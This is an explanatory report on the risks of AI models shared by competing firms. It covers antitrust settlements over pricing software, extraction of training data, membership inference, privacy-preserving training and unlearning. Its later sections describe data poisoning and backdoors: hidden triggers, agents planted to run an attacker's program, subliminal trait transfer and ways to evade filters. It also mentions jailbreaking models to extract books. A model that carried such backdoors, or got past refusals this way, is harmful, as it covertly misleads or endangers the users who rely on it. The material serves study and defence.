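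In November 2025 RealPage and the federal government agreed to a settlement with separate rules for running the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. In training, RealPage may use competitors' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. The settlement also bars three existing models from distinguishing areas smaller than a state, and bars future models trained on such data from distinguishing areas within the country at all. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

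A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). WSOC-TV reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) lists nine states that are still suing and reports that around the start of October the court refused to dismiss their case.

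Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. None of these outcomes establishes whether software like RealPage's is illegal.

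Since January 2026, California's competition law has included a rule specifically for shared pricing software. The rule covers any "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as software that has two or more users and uses competitors' data to set prices or terms. A language model that reads two builders' costs and suggests a price to each would probably fit that description. Among other things, the law forbids using or distributing such software as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade, according to WilmerHale's *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025).

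The purpose of a question can matter more than how much the answer reveals. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that research groups could avoid competing by asking a trusted model whether they are working on the same problem and receiving only a yes or no. If two builders used the same system to learn whether both planned to bid for a tunnel, and one then did not bid, they could be dividing the market, which competition law prohibits. Asking whether their combined crews would be enough for a joint bid is easier to defend if neither could build the tunnel alone. A client who asks the model which of two sealed bids for the tunnel is lower is running an ordinary tender.

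## What a model reveals after training on firms' data

A stateless model retains nothing from two builders' crew schedules after it answers their requests. But training changes the weights used for every later request, so premise 1 requires that the weights not depend on any customer's data. If the provider breaks this premise and trains the shared model on Firm A's bids, Firm B could benefit in three ways.

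- **Extraction.** The model writes out part of a bid, word for word or nearly so.
- **Membership inference.** Firm B already has a document, perhaps a leaked draft, and works out from the model's behaviour whether the provider trained on it.
- **Influence without copying.** The model learns a method from Firm A's bids, such as a quicker way to sequence tunnel work, and suggests it to Firm B in new words.

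Researchers have measured extraction far more successfully than influence, although losing a method could cost Firm A more than losing a paragraph.

### Verbatim copies

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one document it is

loss = −log [P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where x₁ to xₙ are the document's tokens and each P is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. A model that knew the document by heart would give every token a probability of 1, and the loss would be zero.

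Large language models can memorise some of their training text, although many people assumed they would memorise little because they train on so much text and see most of it only a few times. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seemed to fit that assumption because its average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. That average did not rule out memorising particular passages. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples to which the model assigned unusually high probability, for example in comparison with a second model. Over 600 were exact copies of training text, including one that contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Some of the copied text came from a single document, though OpenAI had gone through the whole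 training set about 12 times.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much training data an outsider could recover from a model without already having that data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They had found that, apart from quotations, newly written news articles shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with older training data, and they doubled that length to be safe. In nine open models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, memorised text made up between 0.2% and 1.4% of the output.

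Researchers recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 by telling it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped responding like a chatbot and produced training text at 150 times the normal rate. The model had at first seemed much safer because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant, which hid the memorised text without removing it.

An attacker who knows how a document begins can more easily extract the rest from a model trained on it. Many models can reproduce roughly 1% of their training passages word for word when given the preceding 50 tokens or so. Firm B may know how parts of Firm A's bid begin, because both firms fill in the same tender forms.

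Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a novel and asked it to continue word for word. Two of the models refused, so the researchers used best-of-N jailbreaking, swapping letters and shuffling words in the instruction until a variation worked. Then they repeatedly asked for more. They measured the result as

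near-verbatim recall = m / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m the number of matching words, in the right order, in long passages. A passage had to contain at least 100 matching words with only small gaps between them, so common phrases did not count. The table shows the best result for each model on the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers only the requests for more text, not the jailbreak.

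| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by risk. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models are more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

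Text from a bestselling novel is unusually easy to extract from a model because copies and quotations of the novel are all over the internet. A confidential bid might occur only once in the training data. But a model can reveal text from a single document, as GPT-2 did, at least when the developer trains on it repeatedly. The risk to Firm A is probably greatest if the provider fine-tunes the shared model on many passes through a small collection of bids.

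### Why short matches prove little

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Its researchers fine-tuned each model on one author's work, then gave it summaries of short excerpts from a different book and asked it 100 times to write each excerpt in full. They counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. Prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases wanted to cite the study, which Cooper criticised in September 2026 in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

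Cooper points out that this produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" will sometimes match by chance. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries may also give away the wording, and the study has no control test to show how many matches would occur without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but not that they support the 85–90% figure.

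Cooper also considers it well established that fine-tuning a model on new data can bring out text from its earlier training. This matters if a provider lets customers fine-tune its models. Suppose the provider had trained the base model on Firm A's bids and taught it to refuse requests for them. Firm B could then have the same model fine-tuned, which might undo the refusals.

The 50-token minimum suits copyright disputes better than trade secrets. Firm A's most valuable secret may be its cost of $31,000 per metre for lining a tunnel, which is only a few tokens long. If the model gives Firm B this figure, the match doesn't prove extraction, because there are only 21 round thousands from $25,000 to $45,000 and a sensible guess might be right. But Firm B can use the figure whether or not it counts as extraction. Published extraction rates are therefore a poor measure of how often models reveal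 short facts.

An unpredictable string in a model's output is better evidence of memorization than a price of the same length. Carlini and colleagues recovered random 128-bit identifiers, which are only 36 characters long when written out but practically impossible to guess.

### Whether a document was in the training data

Firm A could use membership inference to check whether the provider has trained the model on the firm's files. The simplest method compares losses, because a model usually has a slightly lower loss on a document from its training data than on a similar new one.

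The difference is often too small to be useful. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. Developers train on a very large dataset but go through it few times, so each text has little effect. Text outside the training data can also closely resemble text in it, as when a new bid shares half its sentences with an old one.

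Combining many documents makes the test stronger. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined scores from individual paragraphs and succeeded with whole documents and collections, for both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Suppose training on a paragraph lowers its score by a twentieth of the normal variation between paragraphs. That difference is too small to detect in one paragraph, but averaging over 10,000 independent paragraphs makes the random variation 100 times smaller, so the difference is then five times the variation. A builder with decades of bids can therefore detect training more easily than somebody who has written one memo.

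*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that even a large difference would not prove the model was trained on Firm A's bids. To call a score suspicious, Firm A has to know what score the same model would have produced without training on its bids, and it has no such model to test. Other differences between Firm A's files and the comparison texts, such as their age or style, could produce the same result.

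Firm A can get better evidence by preparing a test before the provider sees its files. It could make up 1,000 random reference codes, choose one by lottery, and put only that one in its bids. Later it would check the probability the model assigns to each code. If the provider has not trained on the bids, the chosen code has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability. The test requires a service that reveals probabilities, and many don't. A provider that cleans its training data might also remove the code. The test can't detect whether the model has learned anything from the methods described in the bids.

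### The Navier-Stokes dispute

A dispute in mathematics in September 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a method to its source. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof.

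Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been studying related problems for almost a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a tool for writing software, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster wrote that they had put all their drafts into Codex. According to an account quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. The employees replied that it did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and "did not get an answer", but he did not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts.

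OpenAI said it had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and found the proof on 5 September. According to its announcement, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

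De-identification removes names and other personal details. It can protect a person who asked about an illness, but a proof strategy or a builder's method for estimating drilling costs can be just as useful without its author's name.

The next evening, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger statement, saying "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. On a mathematicians' social network, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out something it could not rule out before.

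The two statements are compatible. The denial's two months go back to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts. The first statement set no time limit. OpenAI may have excluded all recent usage from its training data, which would explain why the denial is so certain and why it goes back only two months, but this is a guess. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

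Comparing the proofs does not settle the question either. OpenAI pointed out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. For the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the pair proved that a flow can break down when an outside force acts on it, while OpenAI proved this without such a force. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof does use an outside force. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes that proof's strategy as closely related to earlier suggestions by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind the pair's results. The two groups' approaches could therefore be similar because both drew on the same published work.

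A different proof would not rule out influence, since a model could learn a general technique from the drafts and use it in a new way. Measuring the influence would require retraining the model without the drafts and comparing how often each version found a proof. Outsiders don't have the weights or the training data. OpenAI has both, but repeating the training and the search would be very expensive, and the public would still have to trust its report of the result. Neither side has publicly proved its claim.

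Checking a record of the training data would take less work. OpenAI could let an independent auditor search it for the drafts. A signed list of file hashes would be less useful, because de-identifying or rewriting a draft completely changes its hash. The provider would therefore also have to record which original files each training text came from.

The terms of the pair's accounts might have helped, because OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. But Live Science reports that it was unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had used. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether a competitor could find out what any company will do next by asking a later model, if somebody had discussed that company's plans with ChatGPT.

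OpenAI started its project because of a rumour, so some of the influence in this case did not involve a model. Willison suggests that just knowing that a solution exists may now be enough to start an expensive search for it. Likewise, if Firm B hears that Firm A has found a way to build the tunnel for $40 million, it can set its own agents to look for a way to do the same.

### A mathematical limit on influence

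Nobody needs to trace a particular idea if the training process limits how much any contribution can change the model. Differential privacy is a definition of such a limit. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one unit, which D contains and D′ does not. Let M be the training process, which includes some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

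P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the unit matters. If both are zero, the two probabilities are equal, as in the isolation equation. Anything Firm B does with the finished model is covered too, since no amount of questioning can get more out of the model than training put in.

Suppose Firm B initially considers it equally likely that the unit was or wasn't in the data. Leaving δ aside, its best guess after studying the model is right with probability at most

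e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 88% for ε = 2. An ε of 2 is therefore a fairly loose limit, though a real attacker will often succeed much less often than the limit allows.

The usual training method has two changes from ordinary training. At each step, the software calculates how the weights should change to reduce the loss on each passage in a batch. It shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed size C, so no passage has an outsized effect. It then adds random noise before updating the weights:

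update = [clip(g₁, C) + … + clip(g_B, C) + noise] / B,

where gᵢ is the change calculated from passage i, clip shrinks it to size C if necessary, and B is the number of passages. The noise grows in proportion to C and drowns out the effect of a single passage. A pattern that occurs in thousands of passages adds up and survives.

This works well for learning grammar but poorly for learning rare facts. Carlini and colleagues noted that the method makes models miss uncommon examples and increases training time. A builder would probably notice the missed examples most, because the useful lessons in old bids often concern unusual ground conditions or one-off problems.

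### Protecting one passage or a whole firm

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data and detected no memorisation.

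The protection reduced the model's quality considerably. VaultGemma scored 11% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On difficult school science questions, VaultGemma scored 26% and Gemma 3 scored 38%. Most of those questions have four possible answers, so guessing would give about 25%. Google likened VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

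Firm A also has to look at the unit that the guarantee protects. For k passages, the general rule multiplies ε by k and replaces δ with

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The table applies this rule to VaultGemma's figures.

| Passages from one firm | ε | δ at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | More than 1 |

For ten passages, e^ε is about 485 million, so the limit would allow Firm B to be almost certain that Firm A's text was in the data. For 13 passages, δ is above 1, so the inequality holds for any training process. Thirteen passages fill about 40 pages, and a single 200-page bid contains more than 60 passages. A firm that contributes thousands of passages gets practically no guarantee from this rule.

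The rule describes the worst case, so it does not show that a model trained this way would reveal a 200-page bid. A direct calculation for a particular training run may give a tighter limit. But Google acknowledges that VaultGemma can learn a fact that occurs in many passages. If Firm A uses the same labour rate in every bid, the model could still learn that rate even though each passage is protected separately.

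The provider can instead make the whole firm the protected unit, so that D and D′ differ by everything Firm A has contributed. This would be the right guarantee for rivals, but it works badly for small groups. Suppose the provider wants to publish the average cost overrun of n firms, each somewhere between 0 and 100%. Changing one firm's figure can move the average by up to 100/n percentage points. The standard method for a single number adds noise with an average size of

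100 / (n × ε) percentage points.

With ε = 1, the noise averages 0.02 points for 5,000 firms, which hardly matters, but 20 points for five firms, which makes the published figure nearly useless. Five builders who want to learn from one another's records need each builder's records to have a large effect on the result, and firm-level protection removes that effect.

### Separate adapters and removable modules

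The provider can avoid this trade-off by giving each firm its own adapter and leaving the base model unchanged. If the software always loads the right adapter, Firm B's answers do not depend on Firm A's training files. This guarantee is stronger than differential privacy with any ε above zero, and it protects methods and short facts as well as whole passages.

With separate adapters, however, the firms learn nothing from one another. Suppose five builders each have records of 40 comparable projects. The random error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so an estimate from all 200 is about 2.2 times as precise as one from the 40 available to each builder's adapter.

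FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model that the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, lets firms share some of that learning and withdraw later. Each data owner starts with the same public model and trains a new expert, or sub-network, using its own files and machines. The public part stays frozen during this training so that experts made separately will work together. The owners then give the finished experts to the developer, who combines them into one model.

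If Firm A withdraws, the developer removes its expert and the part of the router that leads to it. The remaining weights never depended on Firm A's files, so this removes the files' influence completely without retraining. But while Firm B can use the expert, it may be able to extract text from it or benefit from Firm A's methods. FlexOlmo suggests that owners worried about extraction train their experts with differential privacy, which would bring back the problem of choosing the protected unit.

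Adding the separate experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tests. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together with the same amount of computation. Separate training therefore need not reduce performance much on general tests. The loss could be larger where a pattern shows up only in combined records. If five builders have each had two overruns in wet clay, their separate experts might not learn to expect them, though the ten cases together would have made the pattern clear.

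*Permissioned LLMs* (2025) deals with a company whose employees have different access rights. Software loads adapters according to the user's permissions, so enforcement does not depend on the model withholding information. The simplest version has one adapter for each group of files. For users who may see several groups, the system can either merge the adapters, which may reduce accuracy, or train a new adapter on each permitted combination. Ten groups have up to 1,023 combinations, so a company would have to limit training to the ones it needs.

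The study measures how much better the model performs with the right permission than without it. A large difference shows that the switch has an effect, but the guarantee comes from keeping the forbidden adapter out of the calculation. Between rivals, this arrangement protects data as well as separate adapters do, with the same loss of shared learning. It is more useful inside Firm A, where the tunnel team may need to share its records with the finance department but not with a subcontractor.

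### Federated learning

In federated learning, firms train one model without putting their files in one place. A central server sends the current weights, W, to every firm. Each firm trains on its own files for a while and returns only the change in the weights. The server then calculates

new W = W + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + … + (n_k/n) × Δ_k,

where Δᵢ is firm i's change, nᵢ the number of examples it used, and n the total number. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

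Federated learning keeps the files with their owners, so someone who breaks into the server does not find a store of bids. The firms also keep most of the benefit of learning together, because the finished model draws on everyone's data. But the model's weights still depend on Firm A's files, and Firm B can try to extract text from the model just as it could if the provider had trained on a central collection. Federated learning alone therefore does not restore premise 1.

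The changes in the weights can reveal training text too. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the firms' changes. As with average costs, two firms are too few for this to hide anything, and four firms in a group of five can work out the fifth's change if they share their own with each other. The firms could also add enough noise to satisfy firm-level differential privacy, but a group of five would again lose most of what it hoped to learn.

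### Removing data after training

If Firm A discovers that the provider has trained on its bids, it can ask for unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if the bids had never been there. The standard to meet is

P(unlearned model is in S) ≈ P(model trained without Firm A is in S)

for every set S of possible models. Retraining without the bids meets it exactly. All the other firms' contributions remain, but the provider has to pay for the training again.

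The provider can reduce retraining by planning ahead. If it divides the data among five separate models and combines their answers, it only has to retrain the model that used Firm A's files. However, each model learns from a fifth of the data, which usually makes it weaker, and the models miss patterns that span more than one part.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to give Firm A's text a low probability. This takes much less computation, but a model that no longer produces a passage may still contain it. ChatGPT rarely produced memorised text until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that drew it out, and fine-tuning can bring back text that ordinary questions do not. If the unlearned model doesn't produce Firm A's bids when asked, that is therefore weak evidence that they have been removed. Adjusting the weights too strongly can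 also damage what the model learned from others, because the wording that makes Firm A's bids recognisable overlaps with every other builder's.

Unlearning also requires the provider to know which data to remove. It can easily find the original bids, but it may have used them to write summaries, practice questions or examples for another model. A provider that could not say whether de-identified usage data had influenced its model would struggle to find all of this derived material. Even exact retraining would not take back the answers Firm B has already received.

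## How training data can corrupt a model for everyone who shares it

Keeping customers' data out of training protects Firm A's secrets, but premise 1 also requires that nobody with a stake in Firm B's bids can influence the weights. Poisoning means adding training data designed to change a model's behaviour. Both suppliers and rivals can do it.

### Why tests miss a backdoor

If the same kind of text follows one unusual phrase in enough training documents, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Its behaviour hardly changes when the phrase is absent. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

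Suppose a maker of tunnel bolts wants builders to choose its products. A poisoned model might compare suppliers fairly unless a request mentions wet clay, when it would rate this maker's bolts slightly above better ones and give plausible reasons. Firm A and Firm B share the model, so both would specify the bolts.

The provider tests the model before release, but it would have to ask about bolts in wet clay. If a share p of requests contains the trigger, a test of n random requests includes at least one of them with probability

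1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 5,000 questions has about a 5% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see a sensible-looking recommendation of a real product. A service that answers ten million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times daily.

A preference that shows up in every answer is much easier to find, and it may not last. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained small models on web text that included some praise for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, the figure rose from 52.5% to 71.5% for a model with 1.3 billion weights.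 After ordinary fine-tuning as an assistant, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning. A bolt maker that relied on crude praise would probably have little effect on a large commercial model.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously used the percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

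The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

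The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that training set would have to plant about 155,000 such documents, and more for a larger set. If 250 are enough for a model of any size, the attack becomes relatively easier as models grow, because there are more places to plant them.

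Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

These results don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a leading commercial model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. The pretraining experiments planted only backdoors that made the model write gibberish or, in a smaller test, switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not check whether those backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours, such as slightly favouring one maker's bolts in wet clay, need more documents.

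The constant number also applies only to targeted behaviour. General damage does depend on the poisoned share, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

damage = C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make the best-known models useless. By this formula they would need a noticeable share of all training data, whereas a bolt maker with a narrow aim might need very little.

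### A backdoor that survived later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested two of the points that Souly and colleagues had left open. They planted a harmful action in agents that type commands on a computer, then put these models through the usual later stages of training with clean data. The trigger was meant to make the models download and run an attacker's program.

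Hu and colleagues used two triggers in experiments where poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a particular company's name in a file path, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. They ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

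| Model size | Company name as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% success rate looks high because it counts any success within 32 tries. The average chance on each try could be as low as 8%. But a shared model gets many tries because many customers use it, and an attacker may need only one success.

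The company-name trigger is more worrying for rivals. It also worked on file paths that had never appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to react to the name in general. Firm A could in principle plant a backdoor that activates only on Firm B's machines, where no other customer would see it.

Ordinary tests did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they never issued the command in response to a standard set of requests without the trigger.

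This attack needed far more poisoned documents to work reliably than the one in the gibberish experiment. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1% rate. Hu and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so their results don't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this kind of behaviour.

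Their backdoor grew stronger with model size, while the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded faster in larger models. Perhaps fine-tuning on clean data overwrites opinions that come up in ordinary conversation but not a rule that no example in that data involves. This is only a guess, because the two studies also poisoned their models in different ways. Neither study tested a model anywhere near commercial size.

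### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A provider may not be able to protect its model by reading the training data and removing anything suspicious. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, shows why. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
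2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often picks cats.

The original work found this when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Making the teacher favor cats changes its weights a little, which slightly alters everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those numbers through a similar change to its own weights. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training on the numbers installed a single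 direction in the student that closely matched the teacher's.

Later work found that a shared starting model makes the effect far stronger but is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students trained on a teacher's numbers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than every control did, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the share was 19% and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

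Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it depended on the instructions in the context. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training but 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights.

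In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same method to transfer a backdoor, which could harm a builder in a way that a liking for wolves would not. Their teacher model answered in French when a request contained a woman's name. The student model trained on number sequences that contained no names or French, and it learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token as well as the tokens it chose. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and none with a man's name. An inspector could have read every line of that training data without finding the trigger or the behaviour.

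Providers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), and the two often share a base model. If the bolt maker's poison got into the teacher, the student might still pick up the preference even if the provider deleted every mention of bolts from the teacher's output.

### Filters and records of origin

Data filters can catch carelessly poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a word-frequency check and a language model acting as judge each found every example containing a strange trigger word. They then built a dataset that was much harder to filter. They had a teacher model with a hidden bias towards, say, the United Kingdom write short answers to everyday questions, and removed every answer that seemed to show the bias.

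A filter given full details of how the poison worked and what it promoted flagged less than 6% of the examples. After training on the remaining data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, even though the teacher was a different company's model. The rate was 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model rewrite every answer in the training data reduced the rate only to 44%. A GPT-4.1 trained on clean data almost never named the United Kingdom.

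The main experiments gave the attack an unrealistic advantage by poisoning the whole fine-tuning dataset. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' work. Two thousand poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A provider could therefore weaken this kind of poison by mixing in data from other sources, but that would do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that clean data can even strengthen some backdoors.

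Filtering pretraining data is harder because of its size. Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to public web pages, then ran the pages through the filters used for an open model's training data. They estimated that 0.13% of the comments would end up in the final data, so getting 250 in would take about 190,000 attempts. That is a lot of spam, but an automated campaign could post it. A filter built to catch poison would have to be nearly perfect, because one that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still let 250 through.

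Data provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from, helps the provider guard against poisoned data without having to recognise it. The provider can give less weight to pages that anybody may edit, or leave them out. For fine-tuning, it can use only material from sources it has vetted and exclude customers' data, which removes Firm A's most direct way to influence Firm B's answers. Because of subliminal learning, the provider also has to record which model wrote any machine-written text and what that model was trained on.

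Records of origin have limits too, because a vetted source can still be wrong or get hacked. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can poison the datasets and partly trained models that developers take from others for the later stages of training. A provider that used only vetted text for pretraining would also have to exclude most of the web, which would probably make the model worse at almost everything.

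### Searching the finished model

If someone may have poisoned the training data, the provider can check the trained model for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented a scanner that can do this without advance knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to write out fragments of memorised text, then tests pieces of them as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

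*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights, and the backdoors had a fixed output, such as one set sentence. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect, and advice on bolts would be worded differently every time.

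Triggers based on meaning may be even harder to find. A mention of wet clay could be worded in hundreds of ways, so the scanner would have no single phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. When the model wrote freely, only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it.

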